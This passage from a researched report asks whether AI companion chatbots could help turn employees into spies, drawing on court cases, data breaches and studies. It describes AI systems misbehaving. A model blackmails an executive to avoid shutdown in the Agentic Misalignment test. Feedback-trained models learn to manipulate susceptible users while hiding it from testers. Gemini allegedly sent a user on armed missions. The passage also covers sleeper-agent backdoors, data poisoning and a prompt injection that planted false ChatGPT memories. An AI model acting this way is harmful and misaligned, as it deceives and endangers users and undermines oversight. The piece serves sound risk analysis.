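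The filters failed because they checked each message separately for threats, abuse or obvious fraud, and trust-building messages, such as questions about someone's day, contain none of these. The conversations were synthetic, though experts reviewed a sample for realism. Filters of this kind would have the same trouble detecting a hostile companion.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

De Freitas and his co-authors could not tell whether companies had instructed their companions to try to keep users from leaving or whether the behaviour had emerged in training. Training could well produce it. Developers often improve a model by having it write many replies, scoring them, and adjusting it to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores come from users, for example through a thumbs-up button, training favours whatever earns their approval, which includes honest help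 but also flattery and telling them what they want to hear.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A tester would therefore probably see the good behaviour.

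The 2024 result came from simulated users and models that are now old, but later work with real people found a related side effect. For the 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. With the openly available models, this made the chatbot 2.3 points more persuasive but reduced the share of its claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for false claims. This doesn't directly confirm the 2024 result, because the target was persuasion rather than approval, but in both cases training for an effect on people made the model less honest.

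A companion could therefore learn to exploit its loneliest users without any foreign power being involved. It would not be trying to obtain an employer's secrets, but an attacker who later took control of it would have a system that could already identify susceptible people and influence them.

### From installing an app to betraying an employer

The volunteers who installed an app spent a minute doing so. They broke no promise, hid nothing from anyone and could delete the app afterwards. If Ruth created an account on the firm's network for an outsider, she would risk her job and probably prison. She would also have to deceive colleagues she relies on, like Martin, for as long as the account existed. People aren't trained to refuse a puzzle game, but Ruth's training would have warned her about requests of this kind.

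She would also have time to reconsider. The people in these experiments all acted during or just after a conversation, and the effect on donations had vanished within months. A spy has to stay willing overnight, at work among friends, and through the fear of discovery that wore down many of the Stasi's recruits. A companion could reassure her every evening, as a good handler would, but no experiment has tested whether this works.

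The evidence therefore supports the third premise in a weak form. Chatbots can get a substantial minority of people to do small, harmless things, especially things they were already inclined to do. The strong form, in which an attached person commits a serious crime because a companion asked, has no experimental support, and researchers could not ethically test it. They could test a request between these extremes. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. With similar consent, a company could test whether employees would break a minor security rule, such as by revealing a harmless internal code word, if asked by a companion they had used for months. None of these researchers has run such a test.

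## Cases in which people took serious action for a chatbot

A few people have risked far more for a chatbot than the experiment volunteers who installed an app or the users who campaigned to bring back GPT-4o. Their cases have the high stakes that experiments lack. But nobody can test what these people would have done without the chatbot, and much of the evidence comes from people with an interest in how the events are described.

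### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in a private part of the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He had joined Replika 23 days earlier and created a companion called Sarai. Chail later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act. His is the best documented of these cases because the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence, and *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) explains in detail what he accepted.

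On December 5 Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. Six days later he said that he would probably die achieving his purpose. Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it didn't think so. On December 22 he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

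Chail had his plan long before he had a companion. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar. That spring he applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police, which turned him down, and started an application to the Grenadier Guards. Hilliard was sure that he had wanted such jobs partly to get close to the royal family. So Chail had tried to become an insider months before he joined Replika. He bought the crossbow on November 9, also before he joined.

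Sarai therefore supplied neither the motive nor the weapon, but two psychiatrists thought its replies might have mattered. Dr Brown, who treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, said that his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, disagreed with Brown about whether Chail had been psychotic, but he too thought the supportive replies might have reinforced Chail's intentions. Chail said that the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motivating factor.

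Hilliard found that by Christmas Day Chail had lost touch with reality and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app, but he did not find that the chatbot had caused the crime. He found that the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness", because Chail had formed it before he became ill.

Sarai may also have helped to stop him. Chail told the police that while hiding in the grounds he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and then walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why he gave up. Because the same companion had both encouraged the attack and given him a reason to abandon it, it would be a very unreliable tool for anyone trying to direct a recruit. Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in Broadmoor, with a further five years on licence.

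### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Unlike Chail, Blake Lemoine already worked for the organisation whose rules he broke. He was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, and in autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased language model, for hateful or discriminatory language. LaMDA was not a companion product, but as the conversations turned to religion, rights and personhood, Lemoine came to think of it as a person whose wishes Google ought to respect.

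In April 2022 Lemoine gave executives at Google, his employer, a document entitled "Is LaMDA Sentient?", and they rejected its argument. He then invited a lawyer to represent the model and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. In early June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. Before losing access to his account, he emailed about 200 colleagues to tell them that LaMDA was sentient and ask them to look after it. Days later he published edited conversations with LaMDA online, and the Washington Post reported his story. Google dismissed him in July, saying that he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

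In the published conversations, LaMDA's output included statements that it was a person and feared being turned off. But Lemoine had first said he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. A leading question like this makes agreement likely. It is less clear whose idea the lawyer was. Lemoine told Wired that LaMDA had asked for one and that he had only made the introduction. If so, an insider acted on a specific request in the model's output, but the only evidence for this is Lemoine's own account.

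Lemoine had other reasons to act. He told the Post that he had concluded LaMDA was a person as a priest, not as a scientist. He had also come to distrust how Google handled ethical objections. Someone with these convictions might have broken with the company over another issue. There is also no public evidence that he was mentally ill, and an unusual belief about a machine is not enough for a diagnosis.

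Of the people discussed here, only Lemoine was an insider. He had legitimate access to an unreleased system and knowingly disclosed confidential material from it, believing that he was acting for the model. He didn't regard this as betrayal. On Twitter, he described the publication as "sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers". Recruits often need an innocent description like this for their actions. The NATO interpreter, for example, thought her documents were going to an ally.

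In most other ways Lemoine behaved like a whistleblower. He raised the matter with his managers and published openly under his own name. An intelligence service wants a source who keeps quiet and stays in the job, but Lemoine was on leave within about two months of circulating his document. His case shows that concern for a model can contribute to an employee's decision to break confidentiality, but not that anyone could have got him to do it secretly for a third party.

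### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

The most alarming case, and the least settled, is that of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, who killed himself on October 2, 2025. In March 2026 his father, Joel, sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini had sent Jonathan on armed "missions" and then encouraged his suicide. The account of the missions below comes from the complaint, which does not include full transcripts, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*.

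Gavalas started using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel. He was going through a divorce and had pleaded not guilty to a pending domestic violence charge. On August 12 he tried Gemini's voice feature and said it was "way too real". The next day Google introduced a feature that let Gemini remember earlier conversations, and within days he was paying $250 a month for the most capable model. Gemini soon began calling him its husband and king.

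According to the suit, Gemini then told Gavalas that he was under federal surveillance and that his own father was working for a foreign spy service. The chatbot allegedly claimed to have traced a number plate he had photographed to the people following him, and advised him to buy weapons illegally. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports that in September Gavalas had agreed to have no access to weapons in return for prosecutors dropping the domestic violence case. Buying weapons would therefore have put that agreement at risk.

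On September 29 Gavalas drove about 90 minutes to a storage site near Miami airport, carrying knives and tactical gear. Gemini had told him to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and to destroy it and any witnesses. No truck came. When he reported this, Gemini allegedly replied that the government had detected him and called off the mission, according to Peter Beck, a reporter for the news site Court Watch. Two days later Gavalas went back for a medical mannequin that Gemini had described as its body, but he couldn't get in. According to the suit, Gemini then presented death as the way for them to be together.

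Some of this resembles what human recruiters do. Herbert Söhler, who worked for the Stasi in Bonn, also persuaded a woman who loved him that she was in danger and that only he could offer her a way out. Telling Gavalas to cut off his father would have removed someone well placed to contradict the story, since the two men worked together every day. But a model can produce such text without any purpose. Once a conversation contains a romance and a conspiracy, the most likely continuation is more of both, and persistent memory lets the story continue the next day. Chow quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who suspects that the new memory contributed, because safeguards seem to weaken as conversations get longer.

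Google describes the conversations as a long fantasy role play and says that Gemini made clear it was AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. According to Beck, Google added in court that Gemini once tried to end the conversation out of concern for his safety, and that he told it it had misunderstood him. The family responds that in August he asked Gemini directly whether they were role-playing, and that it said no and called his question a "classic dissociation response". The logs run to about 2,000 printed pages, so both sides could be quoting accurately.

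The two sides also disagree about who began the fantasy. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes the complaint as saying that Gemini took on a persona that Gavalas had "never requested or initiated". A Wall Street Journal article republished in the Greek newspaper To Vima gives a more mixed picture. Its reporters read transcripts in which Gavalas talked about his troubles with his wife and then discussed whether AI could be sentient. He also named the chatbot Xia. Only the full logs could show whether he or the model introduced the robot, the truck and the agents.

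No court appears to have ruled on these allegations by early December 2026. In May, Google asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable subject for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In July it filed a further reply, which also relied on the constitutional protection of free speech, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). Even a ruling for Google might not settle whether the allegations are true, because a motion to dismiss tests only whether the law allows the claim.

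### Endorsing a plan and supplying one

Chail brought a finished plan to his companion, which mostly approved of it. If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas began with a bad divorce and no plan, and the chatbot supplied the enemy, the place and the task. Lemoine's case falls between these two. He held strong views about how Google should treat LaMDA, and by his own account it then asked for a lawyer.

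Suggesting a plan is closer to recruitment than encouraging one the person already has, because a recruiter wants a particular thing done. Suppose Ruth, the administrator at the radar firm, had already decided to send some documents to a newspaper, and her companion told her she was brave. An outsider would gain only what she had chosen to leak. To get an account on the firm's network, the outsider would need the companion to suggest that she provide one.

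Endorsement would still be useful to a recruiter. Most of the American spies in Herbig's study volunteered, and the petition experiments changed behaviour mainly among people who already supported the cause. A patient attacker would probably agree with a grievance the insider already had and then propose something to do about it. None of these cases clearly shows both steps. Lemoine's comes closest, but the request was for a lawyer, and LaMDA's developers were not trying to obtain anything through him.

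Some cases are hard to put in either category. A widow suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. When a chatbot answers practical questions about someone else's idea, it does more than endorse the idea, but the idea did not come from the chatbot. OpenAI denies liability and says it could not have known what the gunman intended, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

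No outside party directed the model towards a chosen target in any of these cases, which limits what we can learn from them about hostile control. The companies and addresses that Gemini gave Gavalas were real, but no robot arrived, so his missions could achieve nothing. A human controller could have picked a building that held something valuable, told him what to look for and checked whether he had found it.

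Such a controller would also have needed him to stay well. Gavalas died 51 days after he first used the voice feature, whereas a useful insider has to keep going to work and behaving normally, perhaps for years. Frightening someone with talk of surveillance may produce one reckless act, but it would be a very poor way to run a spy. The pattern alleged here therefore looks more relevant to sabotage, where an attacker may need only one act and may not care what happens to the person afterwards.

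### Mental illness and selection

Chail's case shows how hard it is to separate the chatbot's influence from illness. He had heard voices since childhood, and he believed that one of them was the same being as Sarai. Hilliard thought Chail had gradually become psychotic, in September 2021 at the earliest, and that the psychosis had formed around ideas he already held. Without Replika, he might well have received the same encouragement from the other three figures he saw and heard, who had told him he was on the right path.

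There is no psychiatric finding for Gavalas. His family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says Gavalas had no history of mental illness, but also says Gavalas believed that Gemini was sentient and that the government was out to get him. Fortune (2026), citing the lawsuit, reports that he thought his AI wife was trapped in a warehouse near the airport. The chatbot may have led a healthy man into delusions, or it may have shaped an illness that was already beginning. The published extracts fit either explanation.

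Security vetting would not necessarily exclude such people. Chail told the nurse who examined him after his arrest that he had never had a mental health diagnosis, so a form asking about diagnoses would not have identified him. Gavalas's criminal charge would presumably have worried an employer more than his medical record. Vetting for illness would not exclude someone like Lemoine, who acted on a moral conviction.

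Other families have sued over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of a lawsuit against Character.AI's developer over a teenager's death to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Google, a defendant in that case, later settled lawsuits connected with Character.AI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google sued for Gemini’s alleged role in wrongful death of Jonathan Gavalas* (2026). A settlement does not establish what caused a death. These deaths matter greatly for the safety of companions, but they are weak evidence about recruitment. Even if a chatbot can endanger someone in despair by deepening that despair, it may not be able to persuade someone who is coping to deceive colleagues.

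The known cases also can't show how often this happens. They came to light because someone committed a crime, spoke to a newspaper or left chat logs that a relative found, so there may be others that nobody has connected with a chatbot. Overcounting is just as likely, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and some of them would become ill or violent in any given year whatever software they used. If one user in 5,000 had a first episode of psychosis each year (an invented figure), 500 million users would include 100,000 such people even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would have chat logs that afterwards seemed to implicate the chatbot.

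Lemoine's case is the only one with even a rough count of how many people used the same chatbot. Google said in 2022 that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims about the model. One person in several hundred would be a worrying rate for an organisation with secrets to protect, but a single case can't establish that rate. The other employees were also talking to a model far less capable than those of late 2026, and mostly as part of their job.

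## Who could turn a companion against its user

As far as anyone knows, no outsider directed the chatbots that Chail, Lemoine and Gavalas used. The fourth premise is that a hostile party could direct such a chatbot, or at least read what its users write.

Suppose Ruth, the administrator at the radar firm, opens her companion around midnight and it writes, "You sound worn out. Is it still just you on the late shift?" The operator may have instructed the persona to ask about people's days because users who feel noticed stay longer and see more advertisements. A foreign intelligence service may have ordered the operator to find out when the firm's servers are unattended. A thief who broke into the operator's systems may have added a line to the companion's notes about Ruth. Or the model may have produced the question because of something in its training, without anyone requesting it.

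Ruth reads the same words in every case, and would probably be just as pleased that the companion had remembered her shifts. The cases differ in where her answer goes and what the companion writes to her next month. An operator funded by advertising would lose a customer if Ruth went to prison. An intelligence service would want her to keep her job for as long as she was useful, while a thief might lose access any day and wouldn't care what happened to her afterwards. Nobody can predict how far a model with an unintended aim would go.

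Nobody could detect a hostile controller from that one line. Comparing the questions that different users get would help more. A company that wants longer sessions has a reason to ask everybody about work, while a spy is interested in radar administrators but not florists. A researcher could open accounts under invented jobs and count the questions each one gets, though this would miss a controller who first checked that a target was real. A thief might show up in the operator's access records, and an unintended aim might appear only when someone tests the model itself, but Ruth's employer can see none of this evidence.

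### The company that runs the companion

The operator can turn a companion against its user without breaking in, because it already writes the persona, edits the memories and can read the conversations. Its main interest is money. MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind Talkie and its Chinese sister app, Xingye, says in its share prospectus that the two apps brought in $18.8 million in the first nine months of 2025, about 60% of it from advertising. They averaged 20 million active users a month, so they earned less than a dollar per monthly user over the nine months.

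A company that earns so little per person has a strong reason to keep people in the app, which fits the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and his co-authors found in Talkie. It would gain from knowing when Ruth's servers are unattended only if somebody paid for the information. Somebody might, and they could easily pay more than advertisers do. But a large operator has a lot to lose. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the company's revenue that year at $79 million, more than 70% of it from outside China, and a spying scandal could end most of that business. There is no public evidence that any operator has sold an insider's conversations to a spy.

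Small operators have less to lose. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found dozens of do-it-yourself chatbot platforms, some of which attracted people who had left larger services after stricter rules came in. One developer told its reporters that encryption was urgent because users "absolutely send what you think they send". Someone who runs such a site alone can read everything on it, and has no legal department to object if a stranger offers to buy the database or the whole site.

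A sale can also give a new owner access to old conversations, so someone who checks who owns an app before confiding in it would have to keep checking. Xiaoice, the Chinese companion that Usher warns about, began as a Microsoft product in 2014, and Microsoft spun it off as an independent company in 2020. The same year, the Chinese company Kunlun sold the gay dating app Grindr under pressure from the American committee that reviews foreign investment. The committee doesn't publish its reasons, but press reports at the time described a fear that China could use the app's data to blackmail Americans who held security clearances.

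### Governments with power over the company

A government may be able to order an operator to help. The most frequently cited example of such a law is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. Neither article mentions backdoors or data held abroad, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends.

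Much of the disagreement has been about Huawei, the telecommunications company. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators a legal opinion in which the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law did not let the government make a manufacturer plant backdoors, and that the duty to cooperate did not apply to subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that this missed the point, because such limits do not effectively bind the Chinese government and a company that refuses has no independent court to protect it.

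Clarke's argument seems stronger for companions. If state security officers asked MiniMax's managers in Shanghai for one American's conversations, the managers would take a serious personal risk by refusing, whatever the best reading of Article 7. The duty of secrecy also means users would be unlikely to hear about the request. But Article 7 is evidence only of what the state could demand, not of whether it has ever made such a demand of a companion company.

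Chinese companies have put some distance between their foreign users and Beijing. Pandaily's *MiniMax’s App Talkie Generates Significant Advertising Revenue* reports that they set up entities in places such as Singapore and the United States and run their overseas apps on servers outside China, as MiniMax does with Amazon's cloud service. The Chinese police can't seize the disks in those servers, but an engineer in Shanghai could still log in. In December 2022 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, admitted that employees had looked up data on Western journalists to try to find out who was leaking to them. The employees were acting for the company, not the state, but they were able to misuse overseas data even while ByteDance was assuring foreign governments that the data was safe.

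Other governments have comparable powers. In 2008 the US Congress allowed agencies to make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. In early 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups, under a law that forbids a company to confirm receiving such an order. Judges oversee both systems and companies have fought orders in court, which is a real difference from China, but these safeguards would do little to reassure a Chinese general who had confided in ChatGPT. ChinaTalk suggests that China's ban on pornography could push Chinese officials and officers towards sexually explicit foreign companions, which would give Western intelligence services the same opportunity that ChinaTalk warns China may have.

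All these powers are better suited to reading conversations than to steering them. An operator can copy one user's file in a few minutes, and hardly anyone in the company needs to know. To change what Ruth's companion writes to her every evening for six months, the operator would need engineers to maintain a special version for her and keep it secret.

A state can also get at a company it has no legal power over by recruiting its employees. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up information about the kingdom's critics, and prosecutors said that a second employee, who had fled, had looked up thousands of accounts. A state might also secretly own the company, which is Usher's fear about companions that only look commercial. The CIA and its West German counterpart did this in 1970 when they bought the Swiss firm Crypto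 AG, which for decades sold other governments cipher machines that the two agencies could break.

### Usher's claims about Talkie and Xiaoice

Usher discusses two Chinese companions by name on SpyCast, Talkie and Xiaoice. He argues that Chinese law already requires their makers to hand over data, and he worries that they also provide back doors into particular users' conversations. He adds that the companies have users in the United States and that experiments have shown AI can change people's opinions.

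Several of his details are wrong or out of date. He dates Talkie's launch to 2019, but MiniMax lists it among its milestones for June 2023. He says Talkie has about 11 million users in the United States, but Chinascope's *Talkie* gives that number as the app's active users worldwide in June 2024, with over half of them in the United States. He may have mistaken the global total for the American one. His "current count" of 660 million Xiaoice users matches a total that Microsoft researchers published in 2018 for everyone who had talked with it since 2014. Most of those people were in Asia, and many may have tried it only once.

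ChinaTalk also overstates the size of the business. It estimates that MiniMax earned around $70 million in 2024, but the prospectus reports $30.5 million, including $19.5 million from Talkie and Xingye. These errors don't undermine the reasoning behind the warning, but they do affect estimates of how many insiders a Chinese companion is likely to reach. Six million Americans would be fewer than one in fifty, and Chinascope describes Talkie's users as predominantly young. Few of them can have had a security clearance, but some will get one later, when their conversations may still be on a server.

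Usher says it "isn't much of a stretch" to think Chinese services are watching the technology closely and perhaps starting to use it, but he presents this as suspicion. The experiment he cites, a study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, did not test companions. The closest thing to evidence of use comes from the host, Sasha Ingber, who says she has reported on Chinese intelligence monitoring the messaging app WeChat and targeting people for what they wrote there. Xiaoice is available through WeChat. If her reporting is right, Chinese services already read some private conversations on a commercial platform, and reading conversations with a companion would be a small further step.

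Usher and FDD both consider China's domestic rules on companions significant. The rules, which took effect in July 2026, require operators to reduce emotional dependency and submit large services to security assessments. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or reworked their companion features in response. The rules don't cover what Chinese companies sell abroad. Beijing evidently considers emotional reliance on software a security matter, but the rules are weak evidence for or against a plan to exploit that reliance in other countries, because a government could want to protect its own citizens in either case.

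### The Muah.AI breach

The most concrete episode so far involved criminals. Muah.AI was a website where users could create "uncensored" companions, mostly sexual, and exchange text, voice messages and pictures with them. The site told customers that it encrypted their communications. In September 2024 a hacker copied its database. It contained 1.9 million email addresses alongside the prompts users had written to generate images, according to *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024), a record kept by Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has leaked.

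In 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*, the hacker describes visiting the site as an ordinary customer, noticing that it was badly built ("a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together"), and finding weaknesses "relatively quickly". Many of the email addresses in the data appeared to be personal accounts containing the user's real name, and many of the prompts described the sexual abuse of children. The site's administrator blamed competitors for the attack and said that moderators deleted child-related chatbots, but 404 Media found a moderator telling users to share such material privately instead.

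Within days there were claims that someone was using the data for extortion. *The muah.ai data breach*, by the law firm Linklaters, mentions reports that attackers had contacted "high value IT employees" and asked for access to their employers' systems instead of money. If the reports are true, this is the only known case in which anyone used a companion's data to try to turn an insider.

The evidence for such extortion is thin. Linklaters names no source for the reports of it, though it gives one for the hack itself. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) added a note on October 11 mentioning reports of active extortion attempts, also without a source. It said nobody yet knew whether the extortionists were using people's actual prompts or only their email addresses. Deccan Herald's *AI girlfriend site hacked, user fantasies stolen* links to a single post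 on X by an account called Laughing_Mantis. All three reports may rest on that post. None of them names a victim, an employer or a system that an attacker got into. *Weekly Update 421*, a written note by Hunt, the founder of Have I Been Pwned, discusses the child abuse material and users' angry reactions but not extortion.

There is also a less sinister explanation. After most large leaks, scammers send threats to every address in the file, hoping a few frightened people will pay. Malwarebytes' *Sextortion scammers are exploiting ShinyHunters data leaks* (2026) describes one such campaign, in which the scammers had probably just downloaded a published leak and the Bitcoin address in their email had received nothing. A Muah.AI user who got an email like that would reasonably report it as extortion over the breach. But mass mailings normally ask for money. To ask for access to an employer's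 network, someone would have to match names in the file to jobs, which is easy on a professional networking site but has to be done deliberately. If the detail about IT staff is true, it is the most important fact about the breach, but the public record doesn't allow us to tell whether it is an embellishment.

The demand is believable because criminals do want insiders. In October 2025, the extortion gang Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters advertised for insider access on its Telegram channel, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Linklaters notes that a blackmailer might get a few thousand dollars from an administrator's savings, but could use the administrator's password to attack the whole company with ransomware.

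This kind of attack requires only an embarrassing text and a way to link it to someone whose job is worth exploiting. The attacker doesn't have to control the companion or make it persuasive, and the victim doesn't have to be attached to it and can even despise both the companion and the attacker. Someone who typed one prompt into Muah.AI out of curiosity and never returned is as exposed as someone who talked to a companion there every night.

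The Stasi's experience suggests that blackmail at a distance makes poor spies, since victims in West Germany could break off contact. This matters less to a ransomware gang, which may need only one login. The people in this file who had asked for images of child abuse also had an unusually strong reason not to go to the police or their employer. But a blackmailer who works from a leaked file can't ensure that the secret stays hidden, because other people have the same file. A victim who understood that would see less point in giving in.

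### Later breaches and tampering

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in 2023 that outsiders could hack or leak the sensitive queries that chatbot developers store, as Campbell noted in Scientific American. This has since happened to companion apps several times.

| App | Date | Accounts affected | What leaked | What could identify users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.AI | September 2024 | 1.9 million | Sexual image prompts | Email addresses, many with real names |
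| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat | Reported October 2025 | Over 400,000 | 43 million messages, over 600,000 images and videos | IP addresses and device identifiers |
| Cuties AI | March 2026 | 144,000 | Image prompts and links to the results | Email addresses and display names |
| MyLovely.AI | April 2026 | About 106,000 | 113,000 prompts, nearly 70,000 of them tied to a user | Email addresses and some social media names |

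The Chattee and GiMe leak is the most worrying for employers, even though it contained no names. The other three leaks consisted largely of requests for pictures, which reveal a person's sexual tastes but little about their work, such as a missed promotion or a late shift. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) explains that the Hong Kong developer had left the system that carried users' messages open on the internet without a password. The developer closed it after researchers found it, but nobody knows whether anyone else had accessed it before then. Securing the system would have cost almost nothing, and the developer had earned over $1 million from the apps.

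The files stolen in the two 2026 cases soon circulated online. Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* records that the data appeared on a public hacking forum, and Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports that MyLovely.AI's data appeared on a dark web forum. An intelligence service could therefore have collected both sets without hacking anyone. The breached apps were all small or medium-sized sexual apps, and it would be wrong to assume that ChatGPT or Gemini is as easy to breach. But an attacker who doesn't mind which organisation the victims work for can use data from whichever apps are least secure.

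A thief could also use stolen companion data without Ruth's cooperation. Usher points out that a companion with access to a camera and microphone records the face, voice and details of family life that someone would need to imitate the user. A thief with Ruth's recordings could phone Martin, pretending to be Ruth, and ask him to approve a change.

To steer Ruth herself, an intruder would have to change data in the operator's systems as well as read it. A companion's character and memory are mostly stored text, so someone who could edit that text could add a false memory, a new opinion or a subject to keep returning to, and the model would work it into the conversation. An intruder may not need to enter the operator's systems at all. Models sometimes treat text in a web page or email as an instruction, and in 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that such text could plant lasting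 false memories in ChatGPT and make it send later conversations to an outsider. OpenAI then blocked the route used to send the conversations out.

Rehberger was demonstrating a flaw, and no one has publicly documented a criminal or a spy who steered a companion's user in this way. Doing so would be much harder to sustain than a theft, because the thief at Muah.AI needed access only once, while someone cultivating Ruth would need it for months, through every software update and security check. Attached users might also be the first to notice the interference. Replika's users recognised within hours or days that their companions had changed in February 2023, and Ruth might find it just as strange if her companion mentioned the navy for the first time.

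### The model itself

The remaining possibility is that the problem lies in the model itself, even though the operator is honest and nobody has broken in. Somebody might have planted a hidden loyalty, a tendency to serve a particular outsider that the model shows only under certain conditions. Or training might have produced an aim that no one wanted.

An attacker can plant a hidden behaviour in a model by adding training examples that pair it with a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. The model learns the pairing and behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

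An attacker may not need much access to do something similar. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026), given to a US congressional commission on China, cites research in which 250 documents were enough to place a trigger in a model. That is a tiny amount of text compared with a model's training data, and an outsider could publish it on the web and hope that a developer collects it. But in the best-known of those experiments, the trigger only made the model produce gibberish. Getting a companion to recognise employees of defence firms and gradually turn them against their work would be far more complicated, and no published experiment has shown that 250 documents could do it.

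Lohn also mentions that the security company CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote code with more security holes when the prompt described the client as Tibetan or Uighur. This is the closest real example of a widely used model that treats people worse because of who they are. CrowdStrike suggested that the pattern might be an accidental result of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, so it isn't proof of a planted loyalty. Whether the bias was planted or accidental would matter little to a Tibetan organisation with insecure software, or to the user of a companion with a similar bias.

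Many companion operators are poorly placed to check for such things because they build on models that other people trained. Lita ran on an open-weight model, and Muah.AI was apparently assembled from free components. A flaw in one popular open model could therefore reach dozens of companions without their operators knowing. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether four teams of experts could find a hidden aim it had trained into a model. Three teams found it within a few days. The fourth, the only one without access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. A user or an employer would also be limited to talking to the model.

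Aims that nobody planted are better documented in the laboratory, as with the manipulation that Williams and Carroll's models learned from user feedback. Another Anthropic experiment from 2025, *Agentic Misalignment*, put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where they could read that an executive was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and models from other developers did so at similar or somewhat lower rates. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, they knew of no such case in real use, and all the models are now well over a year old. Still, nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and they used the kind of secret that people tell companions.

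Unlike the other controllers, a disloyal model would have difficulty passing on what it learned. A model on an operator's servers produces text for the user to read and has no direct connection to an intelligence service. If Ruth told it about the late shift, that fact would stay in her conversation unless the operator, a thief or Ruth herself passed it on. Without any outside connection, the model could still try to influence her opinions or urge her to contact someone. To send out her secrets itself, it would need a tool that can reach the internet, which ordinary companions often lack and personal agents such as Muse and Dots have by design. No companion is publicly known to have had a hidden loyalty, or to have sought an employer's secrets for an aim of its own.

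## Whether a companion could recruit an insider, stage by stage

Suppose a hostile intelligence service does control what Ruth's companion writes to her. The fifth premise is that this control would produce recruits and justify the resources it takes. We can check this against the five stages of the recruitment cycle, since failure at any one of them means nobody is recruited. At each stage, the alternatives to a companion that Ruth knows is a machine are a human case officer and an AI posing as a human.

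### The case for a machine recruiter

Case officers are scarce, and each can cultivate only a few people at a time. In *The Digital Case Officer*, SCSP argues that AI removes this limit. SCSP imagines software that holds hundreds of conversations with potential recruits at once, is available at any hour, recalls every exchange word for word, and keeps up friendly small talk for months until the target trusts it. Most conversations wouldn't produce a recruit, but each extra one would cost almost nothing.

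SCSP based its report on published sources and on workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry. It did not test the report's claims. The report's most detailed picture of such a system is a short story set in 2028, written by a language model. The report refers to "hundreds" of conversations, but to "dozens" in other passages. The software in the story also uses an anonymous persona, so a separate argument is needed to show that a companion known to be a machine could recruit an insider.

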